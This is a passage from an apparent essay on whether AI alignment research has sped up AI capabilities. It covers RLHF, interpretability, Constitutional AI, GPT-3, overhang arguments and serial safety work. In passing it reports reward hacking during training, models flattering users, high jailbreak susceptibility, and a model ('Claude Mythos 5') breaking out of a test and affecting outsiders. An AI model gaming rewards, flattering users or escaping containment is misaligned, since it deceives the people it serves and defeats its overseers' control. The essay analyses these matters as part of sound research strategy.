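Safety research may have contributed as much in a less obvious way, by warning developers about reward hacking, which safety researchers have long studied as a danger. Reward hacking is also a practical problem for a company training a reasoning model, and knowing about it in advance helps the company avoid failed experiments. DeepSeek gave it as one reason for avoiding trained reward models, and *DeepSeek-R1* cites a 2022 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of how models over-exploit the reward models used in RLHF. But DeepSeek said it had seen the problem for itself, so the warning probably helped it little.

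### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what computations a trained model performs. One of their best-known findings is the induction head, a small component of transformers that Anthropic researchers described in 2021 and 2022. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head locates the word that followed the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability that "Dalloway" comes next. The researchers argued that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

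The commenter who challenged Christiano cited an architecture called H3 as a sign that this knowledge was spreading to capabilities research. Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues published it in December 2022. A transformer compares each new word with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. H3 is a state space model, a type of design that instead carries forward a fixed-size summary of the text so far. Earlier state space models needed less computation than transformers but were worse at language. Fu and colleagues found that these models failed at two toy tasks, one of which was the pattern-copying that induction heads perform, and designed H3 to succeed at both.

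Here interpretability did help to improve an architecture, by giving the designers a small, precise test of what their model lacked. But they were already trying to fix state space models, and their other toy task, recalling the item paired with a given cue, was a standard machine learning test that did not come from safety research. They might well have found the same weakness without induction heads, perhaps a little later.

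In his exchange with Christiano, Hendrycks said he could not name a state-of-the-art model whose gain in accuracy came from interpretability, which he called a reliably beneficial research area. Christiano thought interpretability's externalities were often far from zero, especially for work that reveals what models are doing.

Hendrycks's claim has held up fairly well on accuracy. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the model's success to factors including a large enough base model, reliable checking of answers and a combination of training stages, but not to research on the insides of models. Outsiders cannot check the claim for the strongest closed models of 2025 and 2026, because the companies behind them disclose too little about their designs.

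However, accuracy is only one measure of capability. In the same reply, Hendrycks listed efficiency and scalability among the general capabilities that safety researchers should avoid advancing, and those are the main advantages of state space models. In 2023, Dao and Albert Gu developed Mamba, a successor to H3, and also tested it on the induction task. By 2025, IBM and Nvidia had released language models that combined Mamba layers with ordinary transformer layers, chiefly to run faster and use less memory. So interpretability has made a small, indirect contribution to models that people use. These were not the most capable models of their time, and the discovery of induction heads deserves only a small part of the credit for Mamba.

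*Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a list of projects that might serve both aims, includes interpretability. One of its questions on that topic is whether developers can make architectures easier to interpret "without sacrificing quality". This worry about a positive alignment tax suggests that the expected benefits to capabilities were still mostly a hope.

### Feedback from AI instead of people

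In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to be harmless with far fewer human labels. The model first criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and learns to imitate the rewritten versions. Then an AI system, instead of a person, decides which of two answers better fits the principles. Those choices are used to train a reward model, and the rest proceeds as in RLHF. Part of the safety motive was that people will not be able to judge everything more advanced systems do.

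The second half of the method is useful well beyond harmlessness, because AI feedback costs far less than human feedback. *DeepSeek-R1* shows how a developer can use it in general training. After teaching the model to reason, DeepSeek also wanted it to be helpful with ordinary requests. The company used another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled because language models tend to favour an answer for its position. DeepSeek averaged the four scores, kept only the pairs with a clear winner, and made sure the winners were not simply longer. It then used the resulting 66,000 pairs to train a reward model for helpfulness.

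The finished R1 was much more pleasant to use than R1-Zero. Its score on Arena-Hard, which tests answers to open-ended requests, was 92.3, up from 53.6. On the AIME, the score rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 75.8% to 71.5%. R1 also received several other kinds of training, including supervised fine-tuning, so AI feedback explains only part of the difference. Arena-Hard also uses a language model as its judge, which may favor a system trained on another model's feedback. Still, the results fit the earlier evidence that human feedback improves usefulness more than reasoning.

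DeepSeek used these preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that using them for longer might lead to reward hacking. This suggests that DeepSeek could not rely completely on AI judges.

Companies would very probably have discovered AI feedback without Constitutional AI, because human labels are slow and expensive, as everyone who trains models knows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already replaced human raters with a large reward model in October 2022, to avoid paying for huge numbers of comparisons. Lightman and colleagues did something similar for their small-scale experiments. Both examples come from OpenAI researchers who were also interested in safety, so they are not fully independent. But the saving was so obvious that Anthropic's work probably brought the general practice forward by months rather than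 years. Others might not have produced the written list of principles so soon, and that is the part of Constitutional AI with the clearest benefit for safety.

### GPT-3

Christiano thinks that people who care about safety have deliberately sped up AI in one important way. He wrote that any acceleration of capabilities they caused came almost entirely from getting the field to spend more on large models sooner than it otherwise would have, above all through OpenAI's training of GPT-3.

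GPT-3 is connected to safety research through the people who worked on it. Tom Brown, the first author of the 2020 paper, and Dario Amodei, its senior author, had both worked with Christiano on the 2017 paper about human preferences, and both later helped found Anthropic. They combined the transformer and generative pretraining, which others had invented, with far more computing power. The result led much of the industry to believe that size alone could produce striking new abilities.

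No one has measured how much time this saved, but the formula that the previous section applied to ChatGPT gives a sense of scale. Suppose that GPT-3 started the rush to build large models six months early, and that the rush made progress 25% faster. The time saved would be 26 weeks × (1 − 1/1.25), or about five weeks. On these invented figures, one deliberate project saved as much time as a decade of accidental side effects would at the top of Christiano's range.

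The six-month estimate could be too high or too low. In October 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia announced a model with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, so other companies had the means to train models this large. But they were following OpenAI's example, and we can't infer from their speed how long they would have waited without it.

Like Anthropic's frontier models, GPT-3 is therefore not a capability externality, though people often cite it when they complain that the safety community has made AI more dangerous. The complaint may be fair, but giving up research on honesty or interpretability would not help prevent another model like GPT-3.

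Christiano treats the two kinds of work differently. He has more sympathy for the view that safety researchers shouldn't build larger models just to study their dangers sooner. Work affects capabilities more when it aims to increase them. Researchers can also wait until others have built such models, since much of the apparent value of going early comes from easy discoveries they could still make later. By contrast, someone who avoids all safety work with side effects never makes the easy discoveries. Christiano said the question of going early was complicated, but that he found OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments for it unpersuasive.

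### What correlations between benchmarks can show

The conclusions of case studies depend on which cases one picks. Ren and colleagues instead measured how closely models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated with their ranking on the capabilities score described earlier. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

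They defined every benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model. About half of the benchmarks turned out to follow capabilities closely. Besides the two preference tests already described, the results included these:

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Questions about long passages (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
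| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 77.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion (sycophancy test) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

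Stronger models knew more about ethics but flattered users more. They were also no better at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Ren and colleagues concluded that one cannot tell by argument alone which safety problems will go away as models improve.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. Calibration, whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy on one measure and 95.5% on another, the Brier score. For a model that always expresses the same confidence c and is right a fraction P of the time, a simple version of the Brier score is

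(P − c)² + P(1 − P),

where lower is better. Only the first term concerns calibration. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is 99% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident and scores 0.10. The second model looks better because it knows more, so a developer could report a larger model's Brier score as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this kind of misrepresentation "safetywashing".

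Later results agree with some of these findings, though they don't repeat the whole measurement. The MASK study, which has some of the same authors, found that honesty tended to fall as computing power rose. In DeepSeek's own safety tests, R1 gave unsafe responses to jailbreak attacks 85.9% of the time without a separate filter, compared with 36.4% for the weaker DeepSeek-V3, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. The two models share a base model, but DeepSeek trained them differently afterwards, so greater reasoning ability may not be the cause of the difference.

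As with the preference tests, the high correlations are not evidence that safety research speeds up AI. Bigger models do better on both TruthfulQA and school mathematics, but a researcher who gets an existing model to repeat fewer misconceptions does not necessarily improve its mathematics.

A low correlation between a benchmark and capabilities also doesn't show that the research behind it left capabilities unchanged, because that research can still produce a widely adopted training technique. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their method could not have detected its influence on H3.

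Ren and colleagues direct their sharpest criticism at scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. Researchers in this area often use the QuALITY and GPQA benchmarks, and Ren and colleagues argue that many of their methods are general capability improvements under another name. They extend this criticism to process supervision in mathematics, and the history of MathGen gives them some support. But oversight experiments are meant to test whether a person who doesn't know the correct answer can get it from a model that can give it. A model could score very well on GPQA alone and still mislead the person who relies on it.

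When benchmark scores rise with general capabilities, Ren and colleagues see a risk of wasted effort. If larger models will solve a problem anyway, they suggest that safety researchers work on problems that will persist. This is a reason to doubt the benefit of some safety research, which matters when weighing its benefits against its harms, even where it has not sped up AI.

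## Does holding back useful alignment work lead to a faster jump later?

Even if alignment research makes AI arrive sooner, withholding it may gain less time than expected, because this creates an overhang of unused potential that can be realized quickly once the delay ends. Christiano uses this argument to defend RLHF. He thinks that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, so progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realized their mistake. He expects such effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of avoiding RLHF.

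Christiano claims that delay achieves less than it seems to, but he doesn't claim that speeding AI up is good in itself. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* reports that some people go further and think that fast work now makes progress smoother, and that smoothness matters more than having a long time to prepare.

### What an overhang consists of

People can underestimate existing models, as most of the public did before ChatGPT. The later they find out what the models can do, the more progress they have to take in at once.

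Spending on AI can also lag behind what would be profitable. Christiano has called the result "dry tinder", because once investors see the returns, they invest much more and researchers quickly make the easy discoveries. He would much rather that the training run for the first transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion. If no company could raise more than $100 billion for a single run, a developer could still increase its spending a hundredfold after a $1 billion run, but only tenfold after a $10 billion run.

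Finally, if chips keep improving while a method is missing, whoever finds the method can immediately apply it on a very large scale. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, gives this as a reason to be sceptical of slowing AI down. He argues that better chips and more efficient algorithms would make it easier for a future misaligned AI to take over.

Withholding RLHF would mainly have led the public to underestimate language models for longer. It would also have held back some spending, because investors don't fund abilities they haven't noticed. It would have left few chips unused, since RLHF needed so little computing power. Christiano thinks "don't think of RLHF" is an especially bad reason for progress to be slow, because the idea is fairly obvious and takes little time to carry out. A chip factory takes years to build, but a developer that discovered RLHF late could soon have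 applied it to its best model.

### The price of a lost year

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (February 2023) criticized the overhang argument and quoted Christiano's version. Christiano replied in the comments that he found it very plausible, for example, that making AI look a year better today would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year. Progress also depends on chips, growing investment, people learning the field and companies building products. Impressive AI speeds these up, but they still take time.

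Suppose a discovery at the start of 2023 makes AI look as good as it would have looked a year later, and moves the arrival of powerful AI from the start of 2033 to mid-2032. The world loses a year in which AI still looked weak, but the time between AI reaching that level and powerful AI arriving increases from nine years to nine and a half.

Whether this is a good trade depends on what people do with the time. The world breaks even when

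value of a later year / value of a year now = years lost / years regained = 1 / 0.5 = 2.

If a year lost now gained us only a quarter of a year later, that later time would have to be four times as valuable to make up for the loss. If it gained us a tenth of a year, the later time would have to be ten times as valuable. Christiano thinks later time is much more valuable, because people invest more in safety as the danger becomes obvious and because researchers can study the dangerous behaviour itself. He estimates that most of the safety community's work is at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, though he thinks the average difference is smaller.

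Christiano thought in 2023 that faster AI progress was probably harmful by then, even though numbers like these might seem to favor it. In his view it had switched from good to bad around the time of GPT-3. If someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, he wrote, the world might have reached the AI of early 2023 by 2018. Researchers would already have made the easy discoveries and be running larger training runs, so further growth would be slower, and everyone would have had more time to respond. He also thought it fairly likely that he would later decide acceleration in 2023 had been good too, because useful safety work had barely begun.

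Conjecture's side agreed that there was a turning point but placed it slightly earlier, at about GPT-2. ChatGPT came after both models, so on Christiano's own account, any time lost through ChatGPT was probably a net loss, though a smaller one than it appears. His estimate that ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer should already allow for time regained, so discounting it again for the overhang would count the same benefit twice.

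### Conjecture's objections

Conjecture argued that nobody can clearly separate removing an overhang from discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture said that a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text game, knew the trick for years before it became widely known, and that this delay drastically slowed progress. It called it "simply reckless" to get everything possible out of current models as soon as possible.

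Christiano doubted this history. He thought that chain-of-thought prompting spread because models became good enough to benefit from it, and that anyone who wanted a model to do mathematics would have tried it. He also asked what significant gain had come from training models to reason this way, since neither ChatGPT nor OpenAI's programming model Codex relied on it. Nineteen months later, OpenAI's o1 showed a large improvement from such training, an idea that every laboratory already knew about. This supports Christiano's belief that overhangs exist and Conjecture's belief that using them up can greatly increase capability.

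Conjecture's other main objection was that small accelerations compound. Its post showed a rising curve of progress that a small early push carried to a lethal level much sooner. Shah replied in the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that the "small" push in the graph was as large as everything the field would achieve in a third to a half of the remaining time. He added that compounding makes no difference if progress is exponential. Capability at time t is then

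C(t) = C₀ e^(kt),

and a discovery that multiplies capability by e^(kd) moves the whole curve d years earlier. Every later milestone comes d years early, and no more than that.

A defender of the post replied that if a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion and investment grows by 20% a year, the $2 billion becomes $12.4 billion after ten years. That is correct, but all other investment grows at the same rate. If the total was $100 billion at the start, it reaches $619 billion, and the extra is still 2% of it. In both the first year and the tenth, investment is between five and six weeks ahead of where it would have been without the discovery.

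Shah's conclusion holds for any curve on which the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. This includes curves steeper than an exponential, such as one that steepens because AI helps with the research, although another commenter, who worked at OpenAI, suggested that these might behave differently. A lead of six weeks could grow through compounding if a discovery also changes something else that affects the speed, such as how many companies join the race. The slow processes in Christiano's example make the lead shrink instead. The dispute is therefore about which of these effects is larger, and a graph of exponential growth can't settle it.

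The OpenAI commenter also described a case in which removing an overhang would clearly be safe. Pressing a button instantly completes half of the remaining capabilities research, and research then stops until the rest of the world catches up, after which it continues as before. This would give people years to study stronger models without bringing the final danger any closer. But if an overhang were the only thing still keeping the world from powerful AI, removing it would be a disaster. Real cases fall in between, because an impressive demonstration also attracts money and people, and research does not stop afterwards.

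In unpublished work on past advances in AI and other technologies, a participant from AI Impacts found that a large advance seemed to have no effect on the rate of progress afterwards. If faster progress now meant slower progress later, we would expect progress to slow after such jumps. But the data set was small, and the participant had done no rigorous statistics.

Conjecture also wanted arguments for advancing capabilities to meet a much higher standard of proof, because people gain money and prestige by believing them. Shah said this did not match his experience. Alignment researchers he knew faced social pressure to avoid capabilities work, and many felt uneasy about contributing to something that could end humanity.

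### Did ChatGPT end the underestimation?

ChatGPT made it harder to dismiss language models. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators*, dismissiveness was the norm when ChatGPT appeared. Far fewer people now need convincing that AI is important, but people still disagree widely about how large its effects will be and when they will come.

Nearly four years later, most people were still underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still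 too low.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
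| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Some forecasts were closer. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%, and that forecasts were reasonably close on most other tests. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. Todd points out that most people were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

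These forecasts were about how fast AI would improve, whereas people learned from ChatGPT's release that they had misjudged what AI could already do. Someone can know how good today's model is and still be badly wrong about next year's. Todd attributes many of his early errors to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. ChatGPT did close much of the gap that Christiano had in mind, but people who had seen its release were still unprepared for 2026, so the smoother path is worth less than his argument suggests.

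### Did the boom use up the slack?

If early investment uses up potential for later growth, growth should slow after the first rush, making up for the time lost to the early start. So far it has sped up. Worldwide AI investment more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Growth might have been even more abrupt if the boom had begun later, but nobody can observe that case.

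METR attributed most of this speed-up to AI helping with the research. That weakens one of the constraints on progress in Christiano's example, because people need years to learn the field and copies of an AI model do not. As these slow processes speed up, less of a lost year is recovered later.

The boom also created new slack in the form of chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms, rather than more computing, have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, or at most about 320 times as many as GPT-3.

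In *Import AI 467*, Clark quotes figures from Dwarkesh Patel that imply an H100, a widely used AI chip, rents for about $17,000 a year. If it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 8,000 chip-years and cost roughly $130 million. This leaves out salaries, experiments and failed runs, but it is far below the $10 billion Christiano hoped for. If the estimate is even roughly right, a rich company could still increase its spending on a single run many times over.

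The industry's chips already serve customers and run experiments, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a company could move many of its chips to one enormous training run, or use them to exploit a new idea at once. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements in algorithms helped more when developers had more computing power. Forethought takes this as moderate evidence that limiting algorithms without also limiting computing power would not work.

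That finding gives Christiano some support, because withholding an idea while chips accumulate may only make its eventual arrival more abrupt. But it also means that a boom that pays for more chips makes later ideas more powerful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in early 2023 that reaching powerful AI sooner would leave less of a hardware overhang. About a year later he was seeking enormous sums to build more chip factories, and the argument for using up spare hardware is much weaker when the people making it are also adding to the supply.

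### The public warning

ChatGPT also alerted governments and the public to AI, and anyone who blames it for attracting investment should count this as a benefit. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The British government asked the leading companies to set out how they would handle the risks of more capable models, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon published policies.

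The benefit needs the same correction for what would have happened anyway. If the public would have started taking AI seriously when GPT-4 came out, as Christiano believes, ChatGPT gave governments at most fifteen extra weeks. It is also hard to predict what worried people will do. One participant in the 2023 discussion noted that awareness of AI risk had arguably led some people to push capabilities forward harder. People who feared powerful AI helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, for example.

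By 2026, some of the industry's leaders shared the worry. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier"; Clark puts the number at about 1,337. The signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter stated that the world still lacked such tools, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. Three and a half years of public attention had evidently not produced the tools. The letter's immediate cause was the prospect of AI that automates AI research, so it might have appeared at about the same time even if ChatGPT had been released a few months later.

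### A week in 2022 and a week in 2026

Dario Amodei, who had worked on both RLHF and GPT-3, came to favour slowing down. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. He called this period the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", but still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

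The proposed speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) leads with the delay.

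Sixty to ninety days is about nine to thirteen weeks, not far above the minimum of four to eight that Habryka's figures imply for RLHF. However, the proposed wait would delay AI by less than its full length, because the developer could go on working with its older model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, a wait of 90 days costs

90 × (1 − 1/1.2) = 15 days.

A 60-day wait loses 10 days of research progress. If the new model would instead double the speed of research, a 60-day wait would lose 30 days and a 90-day wait would lose 45. Each much stronger model would bring another wait, so the total loss could grow to several months.

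A week gained in 2026 is probably worth more than a week lost in 2022. Researchers can now study models that have broken out of a test and affected outsiders, as Claude Mythos 5 did, whereas in 2022 they mostly had to imagine such behaviour. They also have capable AI to help them. And if models improve twice as fast, so that a generation lasts three months instead of six, an extra week is about 8% of the time researchers have with each generation instead of about 4%. The main exception is research in which each step depends on the one before, which needed the early weeks just as much.

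Companies are also disclosing data and proposing limits in ways that would have been hard to imagine in 2022. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published how the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly they predict text before any later training, had fallen since GPT-3.5. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan replied in December by publishing Anthropic's curve and warning that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For instance, it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay within a limit on loss alone and still make its models much more capable.

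Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown rather than weeks, and probably an agreement with China, because the United States' lead is far too short. If he is right, neither the time lost to RLHF nor a single 90-day wait makes much difference by itself.

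The rising value of time helps to excuse the side effects of early alignment research, but it makes the same side effects more harmful today. If a week was lost in 2018, there were still many years to regain some of that time. If powerful AI is only a year or two away, there is hardly any time to regain a week lost now.

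## Is it enough for a project to help safety more than capabilities?

Researchers who accept that their work has side effects often defend it by saying that it helps safety more than capabilities. This argument draws on differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that anyone could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. For example, he wanted defences against self-replicating nanobots, tiny machines that might destroy the natural world, in place before many countries could build the nanobots.

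It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. In 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, because it could help with other dangers. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people would classify it that way today. He also gives the example of a missile shield, which protects a country but may make it readier to strike first. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) note that the strategy works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and find that both are sometimes possible. Bostrom's 2014 book was cautious, but according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), his latest working paper no longer simply urges caution.

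Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied the idea to AI in a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, a research group. They wanted safety to progress faster than capabilities, so that people develop safe superhuman AI before any other kind. But a project can help safety more than capabilities and still make it less likely that safe superhuman AI comes first.

Suppose that dangerous AI is 20 years away and that safety researchers complete four units of work a year, so they will have 80 units when it arrives. A project then adds two units of safety and one unit of capabilities, which brings dangerous AI forward by a year. The researchers will now have only 19 × 4 + 2 = 78 units, so the world is less prepared even though the project added twice as much safety as capabilities. To break even, the project would have had to add four units of safety, as much as the rest of the field would have completed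 in the lost year.

### Work that extra people cannot speed up

Nate Soares thinks this test is still too lenient, because some safety work takes a fixed number of years however many people work on it. In his deliberately simple model from 2022, aligning a very powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four 25-year chains in which each step depends on the one before, so they need 25 years of what Soares calls serial time, whether four people work on them or 400.

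If powerful AI arrives in 26 years, researchers finish the chains with a year to spare. Suppose that a project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work, which is 90% of the total, but brings powerful AI forward by two years. Each chain has then reached only year 24. Researchers have done 996 of the 1,000 person-years, but they have not finished a single chain, so they fail where they would have succeeded without the project.

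Nobody knows the arrival date that exactly, so suppose instead that powerful AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 20 and 40 years from now. Researchers then have a 75% chance of finishing the chains first. The project moves the range to 18 to 38 years, which cuts that chance to 65%. The table adds two invented figures for how likely other people are to do the parallel work in time, and treats this as independent of whether the chains are finished in time.

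| | Serial work done in time | Parallel work done in time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project; others will very probably do the parallel work | 75% | 95% | 71% |
| No project; the parallel work is in doubt | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| Project | 65% | 100% | 65% |

The project is harmful in the first case and helpful in the second. Its expected harm and benefit are equal when others have an 87% chance of completing the parallel work. Soares's argument therefore depends on two assumptions, that long chains exist and that enough people will do everything else.

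The second comes from a capabilities researcher in an imaginary conversation that Soares wrote. The researcher tells him that alignment will attract the best minds and plenty of money once dangerous AI is close, so the field will have many more researcher-years. Soares doubts that the world is so sensible. Even if it is, he replies, those extra people would have only a handful of calendar years, which is too few for work that takes 25 years in sequence.

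Soares does not object to all alignment research that might advance capabilities. He is more positive about agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals and agency are, because he thinks its progress is more serial. Its researchers are also less likely to publish record-breaking results, and mainstream developers are less likely to notice if they do. He admits that if an unusual idea from this work does bring powerful AI forward, it is more likely to do so by a long way than a mainstream idea, which somebody else often has within months or years.

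### Do such long chains exist?

The evidence for long chains comes mostly from the history of science. Soares cites general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, and doubts that anyone could have produced either without spending years reworking the basic concepts. He thinks some fields also had to wait for a new generation to grow up with a flawed theory and see past it. Three such rounds would not fit into five years. Soares also says he tried several ways of getting leading alignment researchers to work in the same direction, and failed. Each newcomer with an original vision tends to start a new line of research instead of speeding up someone else's.

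Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), where FAI stands for "Friendly AI", meaning AI that is safe by design. He expected safe AI to depend on mathematical insight, and unsafe AI to be easier to assemble from many pieces. Extra workers and computing power would therefore help unsafe AI more.

These are good reasons to expect some serial work, but they say little about how much. Soares chose the figure of 25 years himself and considered it optimistic. His observation about separate paths also supports a more hopeful conclusion if any one of the paths would be enough. Suppose that each path takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely, and that whoever reaches the end first solves the problem. With n researchers on n paths, the expected wait is

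10 + 40 / (n + 1) years.

One researcher can expect to take 30 years, but the first of four should finish in 18 and the first of nine in 14. No number of researchers brings the wait below 10 years, so some serial time remains, but far less than a single path would suggest. Soares accepts that adding people shortens the wait a little. Christiano appears to reject the claim that safety research is harder to divide among researchers, according to a reply in the short forum thread *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*.

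A chain may also include a step that requires a capable model. Before GPT-3, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and spent much of their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. If a chain can't continue until such a model exists, building the model two years earlier lets the remaining steps start earlier too.

AI that does research could make a bigger difference. The simplest possibility is that developers run a huge number of copies. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why adding copies may help less than expected. No number of new engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. In AI research, parts of an experiment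 must wait for earlier computations, and a million AI researchers must avoid repeating one another's work. Trammell adds that hardly anyone has measured how tight these limits are.

If Trammell is right, a large population of AI researchers would finish Soares's 900 parallel person-years quickly but speed up the serial chains much less. That would strengthen Soares's objection, because there is little point in giving up two years now to complete work that AI would soon do quickly.

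However, AI researchers may also think faster than people, as *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* points out, so each calendar year would contain more serial thought. Suppose a 25-year chain consists of 20 years of thinking and 5 years of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks ten times as fast but can't speed up the experiments would finish in 20/10 + 5 = 7 years. But the same speed would help capabilities researchers. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* expects AI to become useful for both kinds of research at around the same time. If so, the deadline would move closer as the chains get shorter.

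So it matters which kind of work AI speeds up most. In August 2026 Anthropic described automated alignment researchers, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that search the literature and try to fix one alignment failure at a time. They work on failures that a benchmark can measure, such as deception or susceptibility to jailbreaks, not on problems whose answers people struggle to judge. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that conceptual research will be harder to automate, because having people think about an argument is a weak way to check it. He also expects automated experiments to help greatly with automating the rest of alignment research.

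Some forecasters go further and predict that most alignment research will happen in a critical period of 6–12 months, with AI doing the work. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) disputes the underlying assumption that alignment research will speed up in step with AI capabilities. So far AI has taken on the measurable work first, much of which people could have divided among themselves anyway. If long conceptual chains exist, no one has yet shown that AI shortens them.

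### What a lost month costs

Christiano accepts that side effects have a price and thinks people should estimate it. In his exchange with Hendrycks he proposed a rule:

value = safety progress − X × acceleration,

where X is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. He compared a project that produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities with another that produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities. A unit is whatever takes a similar amount of labour to discover. The first project is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so the first is better whenever X is below 9. If X is between 9 and 10, the first project still does some good, but less than the second. Above 10 it does harm.

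Christiano did not give a value for X, but his definition of a unit allows a rough estimate. Suppose nine people work on capabilities for each one who works on safety. In the time the capabilities researchers take to produce one unit, the safety researchers produce a ninth of a unit. A project that supplies one unit of capabilities therefore deprives the world of a ninth of a unit of safety research, so X is about 0.11. For X to reach 9, the lost safety research would have to be 81 times as valuable per unit as the safety research the project produced.

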